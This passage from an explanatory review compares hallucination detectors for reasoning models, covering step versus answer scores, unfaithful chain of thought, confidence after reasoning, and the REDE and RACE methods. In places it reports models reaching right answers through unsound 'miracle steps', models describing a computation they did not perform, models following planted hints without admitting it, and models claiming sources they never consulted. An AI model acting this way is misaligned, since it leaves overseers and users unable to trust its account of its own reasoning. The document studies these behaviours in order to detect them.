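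In practice the two scores might differ slightly, say 0.83 and 0.79, but the difference would help locate the error only if particular scores always went with particular steps. A developer could assign scores this way, so that 0.91 meant an error in step 1 and 0.92 an error in step 2, but the score would then be a verdict on the steps, written as a decimal. Ordinary training works against such a code, because a perfect detector of wrong answers gives all of them a risk of 1, wherever the error occurred. Improving the detector therefore does not help it locate errors.

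### Four ways to count pencils

A school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, and 15 of the pencils are broken. How many can it use? Here are four traces a model might write:

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Answer | Where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 81 | right | none |
| B | 12 × 8 = 86 | 86 − 15 = 71 | wrong | step 1 |
| C | 12 × 8 = 86 | 86 − 15 = 81 | right | steps 1 and 2 |
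| D | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 71 | wrong | step 2 |

A perfect answer-level check passes A and C and flags B and D, but it cannot show that B contains a multiplication error and D a subtraction error. It correctly passes C because the answer is right, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the working is right too.

Answer labels also reward a detector for overlooking the errors in C. Compare two ideal detectors, one that flags wrong answers and one that flags any trace containing a wrong step:

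| Detector | Risk of A | Risk of B | Risk of C | Risk of D | AUROC, answer labels | AUROC, soundness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Flags wrong steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With answer labels, B and D count as hallucinations and A and C as correct, which makes four pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. The step checker ranks B and D correctly against A but ties both with C. Each tie counts as half, so it scores 3 out of 4. If the labels instead mark whether the working is sound, only A is correct and the ranking of the two detectors reverses.

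Training on answer labels has the same effect. For example, the loss function for Gnosis penalises a low score for C because C's answer is right, so the classifier learns to treat C as a good solution.

Running the detector after every step does not fully solve the problem. B and C are identical after step 1, so they get the same score there, although only B goes on to a wrong answer. Subhnil and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define the failing step as the one after which the model no longer recovers, so it depends on what the model writes next. A detector that sees only the trace so far cannot always identify this step exactly, unless that text already determines whether the model will recover. They did not measure how much the text left undetermined, so they don't use the proof to explain why their own probes located failing steps so poorly.

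A single score can also hide what kind of failure occurred. Some wrong traces in the study came from problems that the model almost never solved from any point. Others remained recoverable to the end, and a third group became unrecoverable at a particular step. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final answers rated traces from the third group as more likely to be correct than the recoverable ones in 76% of pairs. A differently trained probe on the same hidden states did so in only 40%. A developer using only one of these probes could easily misjudge which failures are worth a second attempt.

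### Right answers from unsound working

Traces like C occur in practice. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rewards only for its final answers. It sorts the flaws in the model's working into six kinds, including errors that happen not to affect the result and rules inferred from a few cases. Trace C resembles what the paper calls a miracle step, in which the correct expression appears suddenly after working that doesn't lead to it.

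The researchers suspected that the model was reaching these answers another way, so they had it answer without any working and kept its 64 most probable replies. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Memorised answers could explain the difference, though the evidence is only a correlation.

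The gap between right answers and sound solutions can be large. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem in a 2024 mathematics competition, the small model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it produced a sound solution on only 26.7%. Stronger models had the same flaw less often. On 32 problems chosen because the small model's correct answers had all been unsound, Mang and colleagues found the flaw in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives similar examples from olympiad problems, including lucky guesses and invalid manipulations of inequalities.

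### Three claims in one criticism

The criticism of self-awareness methods by Sun and colleagues could mean any of these:

- The method gives no verdict on individual steps.
- Its score uses nothing from the reasoning.
- It detects wrong answers less accurately because it does not analyse steps.

The lack of step verdicts follows from the design of any method that returns only one score, and no experiment could change it.

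UQAC and Gnosis both use the reasoning trace, and P(True) can too if the judge receives the full solution. Even then, the judge might base its score only on the last line, so access to the reasoning does not prove that the score depends on it.

Examining a detector's design cannot settle the claim about accuracy, which needs experiments that add or remove step analysis while keeping everything else the same. Step analysis may help a detector that cannot recall the right answer, because the detector could flag trace B by redoing the multiplication. But in the pencil example, the perfect step checker does worse on answer labels than a detector that gives no step verdicts. In the ReTruthQA experiment, the process reward models, which grade steps, beat EigenScore in some tests and lost to it in others.

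### A judge may check the steps silently

A judge could check every step before giving its score, much as a teacher may mark an essay carefully and write only "6/10" at the end. The score would then be based on step checking, even though the output would contain no verdicts on individual steps.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found some support for this. They trained judges to write out their reasoning, label each step as valid or invalid, and then say whether the final answer was right. The reward depended only on the last verdict. They tested the step labels on ProcessBench, where a judge has to name the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none:

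| Judge (4 billion parameters) | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, without written reasoning | 47.5 | 48.2 |

Learning to judge answers also improved the step labels of judges that reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, the labels barely improved. Two earlier types of scorer, which also learn from answer labels but write no reasoning, scored only 45.3 and 41.5 with about 60 times as much training data.

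However, when Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B in the same way, its verdicts on answers improved quickly, while its step labels peaked early and then got worse. They suspect the model found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions.

They also derive a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning reveals about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the judge's written reasoning, Y is the set of true step labels, D is whether the answer is right, and R is the judge's internal representation before it starts to reason. H(D | R) is the uncertainty at that point about whether the answer is right. P_e is the judge's error rate, which H_b converts into bits. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the judge had the true step labels.

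Suppose the judge starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss, and ends up wrong 10% of the time, which accounts for 0.47 bits. If the last term is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps. For the pencil problem, though, a strong judge may recognise at once that 81 is correct. Its starting uncertainty, H(D | R), is then 0, so the bound is no higher than 0 and a correct verdict is no evidence that the judge checked the steps.

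The bound is also weaker than it may appear, because information about the steps may not identify the wrong one. A judge that has found only that 71 is wrong can infer that at least one step is wrong. That counts as information about Y, but it does not distinguish B from D.

Planting an error would give more direct evidence. A researcher could give the detector traces A and C, which have the same question and answer, and check whether the false step in C leads to a higher risk score. A harmless rewording of A would serve as a control, since a detector might react to any unusual text. If the false step raises the score and the rewording does not, the detector has responded to the reasoning. To show that it has located the error, the detector would also have to identify the false step.

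In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) ran a test of this kind on three judges from 2025. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and used a language model to replace one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical version. The later steps stayed the same, so these traces, like C, still ended with the right answer. Shown the whole trace, o4-mini reported an error in 94.2% of cases but identified the exact step in only 68.0%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 88.4% and 55.8%. Even the detection rates overstate how well the judges detect errors, because the judges also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the original, correct solutions.

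A score can also help predict a wrong answer before the model has written the later steps. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model's hidden states. On 89 traces, it had an AUROC of 0.787 using only the first step and 0.800 using the whole trace. The first-step score cannot come from checking later steps. It may partly reflect how hard the problem was, since choosing the response with the lowest risk score from several attempts at the same problem was barely better than choosing at random. The comparison between the first step and the whole trace is also imprecise, since the full-trace probe scored 0.953 on a different set of 200 problems. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between the scores of right and wrong traces grew from 0.11 to 0.38 during the trace, so later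 steps seemed to add evidence there.

### When the trace does not match the answer

Even perfect step verdicts would apply only to the text of the trace, and a model can write one conclusion in its trace and give another as its answer. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, call this a think–answer mismatch. In their example, the question is which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. The model's trace hesitantly settles on Freddie Keppard, but its answer names Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. The mismatch is real either way.)

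They had another model look for such mismatches in wrong answers to two sets of factual questions. The rate was 1.0% to 1.7% for two of the three reasoning models and 4.3% to 4.6% for the third, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on written examples of reasoning. Mismatches are therefore uncommon in these models, and a detector can look for them by comparing the end of the trace with the answer.

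### When the trace does not match the computation

A harder problem is that the model may not have used the steps it wrote. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with correct solutions from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Right answer, error ignored | Right answer, error corrected openly | Wrong answer |
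|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The pencil problem is the kind found in GSM8K, and trace C illustrates how a model could ignore an error. The model writes 86 but continues as if it had written 96. A checker would be correct to flag step 1, but in most such cases the flag would not predict a wrong answer.

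The split between ignored and openly corrected errors is unreliable because it changed greatly with the instructions given to the model that classified the responses, although the share of wrong answers did not. The alterations also differed between datasets. GSM8K problems had changed numbers, while the other two datasets had misleading statements. In a follow-up, Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, so difficulty mattered more than the type of error. They conclude that monitoring written reasoning is least informative on easy tasks, while on hard ones errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The second problem matters less for a detector that reads finished responses. Step verdicts should be most useful on hard tasks, where a false step is more likely to change the answer.

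*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes several ways in which a model's written reasoning can fail to describe its computation. A model may correct an error silently. For example, it may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13. A careful reader can spot this because the text contradicts itself, but a hidden shortcut may leave no sign in the text. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate with other internal calculations but said it had used ordinary column addition, and every line of that description could pass a step-by-step check.

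Some reasoning traces are misleading. When researchers planted a suggested answer in the prompt, models usually adopted it and then constructed an argument for it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though they add that such tests may overstate the problem. Misleading arguments also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites cases in which a model answers "Yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X, so at least one of its arguments must defend a false answer.

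Detecting such mismatches would not replace detecting wrong answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on parts of the trace that should not have supported them. This dependence was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80, but it was not consistently related to whether the answer was right.

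## How a long reasoning trace changes self-assessment

A model that rates its answer after writing a long reasoning trace has more information than one that rates the answer alone, because the trace includes the facts it used and the points where it expressed uncertainty. But the trace also contains arguments for the answer, which may increase the model's confidence in it. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

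### Confidence stated after forced reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, put 270 factual and mathematical questions to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The model had to give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The researchers used a token budget to control how long it reasoned before answering. If it used up the budget, they cut off the trace and made it answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" and had it continue.

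For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers written without reasoning. This method groups answers by meaning and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Groups of seven, two and one give an entropy of 0.80, and ten matching answers give 0. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the accuracy of the answers.

| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 220 tokens of reasoning | Semantic entropy, similar number of tokens |
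|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 / 39% | 0.72 / 55% | 0.88 / 37% |
| Facts | 0.66 / 51% | 0.84 / 53% | 0.89 / 47% |
| Mathematics | 0.59 / 27% | 0.73 / 56% | 0.86 / 25% |

The factual questions are the clearest evidence that reasoning improved the confidence score itself. Accuracy on them hardly changed, so the gain in AUROC probably doesn't come from the model getting different questions wrong. But the model remained overconfident. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, its average confidence was about 80% on wrong answers and about 95% on right ones. The gap widened with longer reasoning, and at about 3,400 tokens the AUROC over all questions reached 0.851.

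Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal estimate of its uncertainty and has to write out alternative answers before it can judge them. Miao and Ungar's experiment is evidence against the first claim, because they extracted a well-calibrated estimate from other models' hidden states. The second claim is more plausible, and Podolak and Verma tested it with a separate reader.

GPT-4o-mini read DeepSeek's traces, listed the candidate answers, and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. The entropy of this prediction served as the risk score. For example, if GPT-4o-mini gave the Eiffel Tower a probability of 0.8 and the Brooklyn Bridge 0.2, the score would be 0.50, and with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it would be 0.06. On the longest traces, GPT-4o-mini's score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own score. Yet the rank correlation between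 the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ranked the riskiness of answers differently.

Two instructions in the prompts made the reader's task easier. DeepSeek was instructed to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so a trace could contain remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that." GPT-4o-mini was instructed to include the correct answer among the candidates even if the trace never mentioned it, which could raise the entropy specifically when DeepSeek was wrong. Without these instructions, a reader might do worse.

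### When step-by-step prompting blurs the signal

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* describes the opposite effect. The researchers compared direct answers with answers to three prompts that ask for reasoning, using eight detectors, four models, four datasets and two rules for labelling answers. Reasoning generally made the answers more accurate, but AUROC fell in 440 of the 726 comparisons with published results, or about 61%. The full set has 768 comparisons, but the published tables lack stated-confidence results for 42 of them.

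Methods that ask the model to evaluate itself got worse most often. Stated confidence got worse in 42 of the 54 comparisons with published results. A version of SelfCheckGPT that asks the model whether its other samples support a sentence got worse in 68 of 96. EigenScore got worse in 48 of 96.

The table averages results over three sets of factual questions and both labelling rules. The reasoning results come from the simplest of the three prompts, which tells the model to think step by step.

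| Model | Stated confidence, direct answer | Stated confidence, with reasoning | EigenScore, direct answer | EigenScore, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

One question was about the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With a reasoning prompt, a model may add that its answer is based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, although it has consulted neither. Its stated confidence in a wrong answer could then rise from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled more answers, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of the 15 samples for EigenScore and 1 of the 20 for SelfCheckGPT, so the samples still contained some sign of the error.

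AUROC can also fall when reasoning has no effect on the scores. Suppose a model gets 40 answers wrong. A detector ranks 30 of them above a correct answer 90% of the time but only guesses on the other 10, so its AUROC is 0.80. If reasoning corrects 25 of the easily detected errors, 5 easy and 10 hard ones remain, and the AUROC drops to 0.63. The detector looks worse even though the user is better off with 15 errors instead of 40. The study compares different sets of answers, so it cannot fully separate this effect from misplaced confidence.

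Whether reasoning appears to improve or worsen a model's self-assessment can also depend on how its answers are labeled as correct. On the HaluEval questions, reasoning lowered the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence from 0.75 to 0.62 when the researchers matched the text of its answers to the references, but raised it from 0.65 to 0.70 when they compared meanings. Measured accuracy rose under both rules, from 30% to 37% with text matching and from 40% to 77% with meaning comparison.

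These results don't directly contradict those of Podolak and Verma. The 54 stated-confidence comparisons in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues* come from ordinary assistant models that reasoned about the question and then rated the finished answer in a separate query. Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, which was trained in long reasoning and was also prompted to reason about its confidence. The chain-of-thought paper did include a small reasoning model in its separate analysis of TruthfulQA, and none of the three reasoning prompts lowered the AUROC of that model's stated confidence. Nobody has tested the differences between the two setups one at a time, so any of them could explain the different results.

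### More accurate verdicts, fewer errors caught

Products that use a detector often need very few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, meaning the share of hallucinations a detector catches when it may flag at most one sound answer in a hundred. The models judged whether supplied answers followed from supplied documents. This is not self-assessment, but the main score was the probability of the verdict token, as in P(True). In one condition the model reasoned before giving its verdict, and in the other the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that it answered at once.

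| Judge | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 81.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

Reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but pushed their probabilities towards 0 and 1, even when the verdicts were wrong. The researchers tracked this by interrupting traces after each token and asking for a verdict. In a related test, models judged whether requests were safe. One model initially gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe, but ended at 99% after speculating about scams. The average probability of hallucination also rose during reasoning for answers that the judges wrongly flagged as hallucinations.

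The effect on recall follows from how a strict cut-off works. With 1,000 sound answers, a 1% limit on false alarms allows ten. If a judge gives 50 sound answers a risk above 0.99, the cut-off has to rise above 0.99 until only ten of them exceed it. Any hallucination below the new cut-off goes undetected, even if its risk is 0.99. AUROC can hide this problem. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning generally improved AUROC even where it reduced recall at the 1% limit.

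Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall on questions about Covid-19 from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model already made few false alarms there. On biomedical questions, recall fell from 54.0% to 23.6%. Averaging QwQ-32B's scores with and without reasoning worked better than using either alone, with an accuracy of 86.0% and a recall of 58.0%. This requires querying the judge a second time.

On the safety tests, reasoning lowered QwQ-32B's recall from 30.6% to 16.8% with token probabilities but raised it from 10.0% to 15.5% with stated confidence. The rise agrees with the improvement Podolak and Verma measured, though stated confidence was still the weaker score. It also gave many texts the same score. If 2% of the safe texts get the maximum risk score, no cut-off can flag anything while keeping false alarms at 1%. On four of the nine safety datasets, recall with stated confidence was zero even after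 reasoning.

### Hesitation in long, wrong traces

If a trace contains useful evidence about an answer, wrong traces should look different from right ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined this with questions about internet protocol specifications, where they could check every claim against a fixed set of documents. (They are a different team from the Lu and colleagues who compared 37 models as judges.)

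Traces that led to hallucinated answers averaged 1,409 tokens and 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 1,029 tokens and 17 hedging words for correct answers. That is about 60% more hedging per token. Explicit reflection, where the model returns to an earlier claim, occurred 9.3 times per trace for hallucinated answers and 4.4 times for correct ones. The text therefore contained signs of hallucination, which the reader in *Read Your Own Mind* may have used.

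Reflection did not reliably remove the errors. The model corrected about 42% of the false claims it introduced itself but adopted 46% of them. In some cases it flagged a false claim as doubtful, then invented a supporting fact and became more confident. When the researchers edited corrections into hallucinated traces, the model accepted 72% of the edits, but the final hallucination disappeared in only 22.5% of cases.

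Lu and colleagues then tested seven detectors on these long traces. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 and SelfCheckGPT 0.71. The other five, which included methods based on token probabilities, attention and hidden states, scored between 0.41 and 0.53. None of the seven involves asking the model for its confidence, so the audit doesn't directly test stated confidence or P(True). Semantic entropy took up to two hours for an input of about 1,000 tokens. It was also sometimes lower for hallucinated traces than for correct ones, because the model kept returning to the same false claim.

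### How REDE removes steps from a trace

If long traces mix useful evidence with a lot of repetition, removing the repetition might help. Fang and colleagues built Reasoning Denoiser (REDE) to do this before the trace reaches a detector. They first labelled the steps in Qwen3 8B's solutions to a mathematics competition, and found that 27% were informative, 24% were irrelevant, and 49% repeated something that a later step expressed more completely.

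The final answer paid less attention to the unhelpful steps. Informative steps had an average attention score of 0.0065, compared with 0.0033 for repetitive and 0.0021 for irrelevant ones. REDE uses this difference as a training signal, so nobody has to label steps by hand:

1. Split each training trace into steps, much as Sun and colleagues did. Score each step by the attention it receives from the answer's last token.
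2. Convert each step to one vector by averaging its tokens' hidden states. Weight each token by 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A surprising token with p = 0.1 counts nine times as much as a predictable one with p = 0.9.
3. Take the 20% to 25% of steps with the most attention as examples of informative steps (T), and the same share with the least attention as examples of noise (B).
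4. Train a small network to move the vectors into a new space where informative steps lie close together and noisy ones are scattered.
5. For a new trace, move all the steps into this space and measure the distance from each to its 15th nearest neighbour. Remove the 70% of steps with the largest distances.
6. Pass the remaining steps to a detector in their original order.

In step 4, the network minimises

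loss = mean_T(1 − sim) + λ₁ × mean_B(sim) + λ₂ × mean_TB(sim)

where sim is the cosine similarity of two steps. The first average covers pairs of informative steps, the second pairs of noisy steps, and the third pairs with one of each. The two λ values set the weight of the last two terms. Without the second term, noisy steps could form a cluster of their own and would no longer stand out by their distance from their neighbours.

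REDE agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of steps when it only had to separate informative steps from noise. Calling every step noise would have matched them on 73%. When the model answered mathematics problems again from the shortened traces, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 80.0%, so the removed steps contributed little to its answers.

REDE's filter does not check whether a step is true. If a trace about a bridge gave the false date 1893 three times, the filter would ideally keep the last mention because the answer depends on it. That helps a detector, which needs the false date in its input, but the filter would treat the correct date, 1883, in the same way.

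Fang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why filtering should help. In its simplest form, the separation between right and wrong traces is

J = (difference between their average scores)² / variance within each group

If the averages differ by 2 and the variance is 1, J is 4. Noisy steps that add 3 to the variance without moving the averages reduce J to 1. The argument assumes that these steps contain almost no information about whether the answer is right. The audit by Lu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because hesitation was more common in wrong traces. A filter could easily remove a passage in which the model considered 1883 and dropped it. The benefit of removing noisy steps may still outweigh the loss of that information.

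### What filtering does to stated confidence

Fang and colleagues had models rate their answers on a six-level scale from "Very Certain" to "Very Uncertain". The first two columns of scores below show AUROC with the full trace and with the trace after REDE. The other columns come from their comparison with existing detectors. RHD is the detector Sun and colleagues built around step scores.

| Model and task | Stated, full trace | Stated, filtered trace | P(True) | EigenScore | RHD |
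|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.645 | 0.495 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.572 | 0.651 | 0.752 | 0.553 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 8B, programming | 0.789 | 0.839 | 0.556 | 0.539 | 0.622 |
| Qwen3 8B, multi-hop | 0.638 | 0.695 | 0.756 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.566 | 0.619 | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.572 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, mathematics | 0.697 | 0.761 | 0.456 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
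| DeepSeek-R1 8B, programming | 0.791 | 0.845 | 0.539 | 0.552 | 0.652 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, multi-hop | 0.509 | 0.596 | 0.653 | 0.581 | 0.630 |

(DeepSeek-R1 8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.)

Filtering improved stated confidence in all eight cases, by 5 to 11 points. Shorter traces alone do not explain the improvement. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3 8B, removing steps at random lowered the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.471, and asking a larger model to choose the steps raised it only to 0.509.

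But much simpler filters did nearly as well as REDE. Removing the steps with the least attention, without training a network, scored 0.597. One of four existing methods for shortening traces scored 0.600, and it beat REDE by 0.873 to 0.864 when the detector was a trained probe on hidden states. Two of the four methods improved all four detectors in that test, although Fang and colleagues write that these methods do not improve detection consistently. The results therefore support filtering in general more strongly than they support REDE in particular.

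Fang and colleagues also do not specify where the trace appears when the model rates its confidence. The printed confidence prompt contains the question and the answer but has no place for a trace. Elsewhere they say that they pass the filtered trace back to the model, and filtering could not change the rating unless the model saw the trace in some way. Anyone repeating the test would need to know the trace's position, since it could affect the result.

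They also tested the method without using the models' internal activity. Instead, a second model, Qwen3 32B, read each trace and chose the steps to remove. This raised Qwen3 8B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.504 to 0.584, about three-quarters of the gain from using the model's internal activity. This version still needs the full text of the trace, so it would not work as designed on commercial models that return only a summary.

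### P(True) against a detector built for reasoning

The same table can be used to test the criticism that self-awareness methods lack reasoning analysis. RHD beats EigenScore in seven of the eight cases, which supports the idea that a detector designed around reasoning has an advantage. The comparison does not include UQAC, the other method that Sun and colleagues classed as self-awareness.

P(True) also does not judge individual steps, yet it beats RHD in four of eight comparisons across two models and four tasks. With Qwen3 8B, P(True) wins on three of the four tasks, including by 11 points in mathematics and 17 on multi-hop questions. With DeepSeek-R1 8B, RHD wins on three of the four. RHD averages about 0.61 on both models, while P(True) averages 0.68 on Qwen3 and 0.52 on DeepSeek-R1. RACE, another detector designed for reasoning models, beats P(True) in five of the eight comparisons.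 In these results, whether reasoning-based detectors are more accurate than P(True) depends on the model and the task.

In mathematics, P(True) scored 0.456 on DeepSeek-R1 8B, worse than guessing, but the same model's stated confidence scored 0.697. P(True) therefore seems more likely to have failed because of how the question was worded, or how the researchers read its probabilities, than because the model contained no information about whether its answers were correct.

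RHD had done better against P(True) in the ReTruthQA experiment, where it led in all three subjects on the 7-billion-parameter model. At least three differences in design could explain the change. RHD used specially tuned weights in the ReTruthQA experiment, whereas Fang and colleagues ran its official code with default settings. Their test uses one response per question instead of matched pairs, so P(True) can gain from recognising hard questions. It also keeps the plainly illogical traces that ReTruthQA left out, and a judge might catch these easily.

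Small samples could also account for some of the differences. The mathematics test has 140 problems, and Qwen3 8B answered 26 of them incorrectly. With so few errors, the usual 95% interval for P(True)'s score of 0.752 runs from about 0.64 to 0.87, which just includes RHD's score. Scores also depend on the rule for deciding which answers are correct. When Fang and colleagues changed only that rule on TruthfulQA, the AUROC of REDE with a trained probe ranged from 0.85 to 0.95.

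Even the methods that seemed most dependable on other data do poorly here. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 in the experiment by Podolak and Verma and 0.85 in the audit by Lu and colleagues, but between 0.41 and 0.73 in these eight cases. The ranking of detectors in one of these studies does not reliably predict their ranking in another.

Comparisons within a single detector are more informative because they avoid most of these differences. REDE changes which steps reach the detector but keeps the question, answer and model the same, which is close to the experiment that Sun and colleagues did not run. Stated confidence beats RHD in four of the eight cases with the full trace and in seven with the filtered trace. Selecting steps can therefore make a self-assessment more accurate, even when the process doesn't check whether those steps are correct.

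## Detectors that examine the reasoning, and a test of whether they use it

RACE, which beat P(True) in five of the eight comparisons by Fang and colleagues, compares reasoning traces as well as answers. Wang and colleagues designed it for answers that seem dependable only until someone compares the arguments behind them. Their example is a vague question from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset, about the city where the multinational company that Robert Smith founded has its headquarters. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gave four responses:

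| Company in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|
| Smith Barney | New York |
| Procter & Gamble, then "Smith & Nance" | New York |
| Ogilvy | New York |
| "Smithson's Insurance" | Washington, D.C. |

Three of the four answers match, so their entropy is only 0.56. Grouping the responses by company gives 1.39, the maximum for four responses, because each trace arrives at a different company. Wang and colleagues count the New York answer as a hallucination, but a detector that compared only the answers would probably rate it fairly safe.

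### How RACE combines the trace and the answer

The theory behind RACE divides the uncertainty about a trace R and an answer A to a question Q into three parts:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q)

H is entropy, and I is the information that the trace and the answer share. Subtracting I avoids counting the same uncertainty twice. Wang and colleagues estimate each part with its own score and add a fourth score for speculation:

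1. Have the model answer once in its default way, then sample five more responses.
2. Reduce each trace to the key steps that lead to its answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model does this, after training on short summaries of traces by a larger model.
3. *Agreement between traces.* For each key step of the main trace, a classifier estimates the probability that each sampled trace contradicts it. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to steps that receive more attention from the answer.
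4. *Answer uncertainty.* Group the sampled answers by meaning and calculate their entropy, with an adjustment for groups whose members are not very similar.
5. *Fit between reasoning and answer.* Show the Llama model the main trace's key steps and measure how uncertain it is about the words of each sampled answer.
6. *Speculative content.* Calculate the share of names in the original trace that do not appear in its key steps.
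7. Add up the four scores. A higher total means a higher risk.

In the bridge example, the step with the date 1893 would get a high contradiction score if most of the sampled traces gave 1883, but a low one if they all repeated 1893. RACE therefore measures disagreement about a step, not whether the step is true. It returns only the total score.

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on four sets of factual questions. The table gives average AUROCs for the six reasoning models on which they could run every method. "Answer uncertainty alone" refers to the score from step 4.

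| Questions | P(True) | Answer uncertainty alone | RACE without step 2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop (HotpotQA) | 0.574 | 0.756 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.628 | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.859 |
| Google searches (NQ-Open) | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.761 |
| SQuAD | 0.547 | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.781 |

Adding the three reasoning scores raised AUROC by 3 to 5 points with the same models, questions and labels. The ReTruthQA experiment did not include such a comparison. However, nearly all of this gain disappeared when RACE used the full traces, which is consistent with REDE's evidence that repetition in long traces hides useful information.

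P(True) looks weak here partly because the judge received only the answer. Its results on trivia also ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 across models.

Agreement between traces was the most useful of the four scores. On HotpotQA, removing it lowered performance by 2.0 to 3.3 points across five models, and on its own it scored 0.75 to 0.80. Speculative content added little: it scored only 0.51 to 0.57 alone, and removing it lowered performance by less than half a point. In a speed test, the extra samples and calculations took about half as long again as generating a single response.

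### Updating the estimate as the trace unfolds

RACE needs finished responses, whereas the method in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) updates its estimate after every sentence. The team collected about 8,200 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and treated each of the roughly 202,000 sentences as a step. Lu also led the audit of long traces about internet protocols.

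Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every step two labels. The step label records whether the step introduces something false or unsupported, and the running label records whether the reasoning so far is in a hallucinated state. In the bridge example, both labels would flag step 3. Step 4 draws a valid inference from the wrong date, so only the running label should flag it. Human reviewers checked 5% of the data and agreed with more than 96% of those labels.

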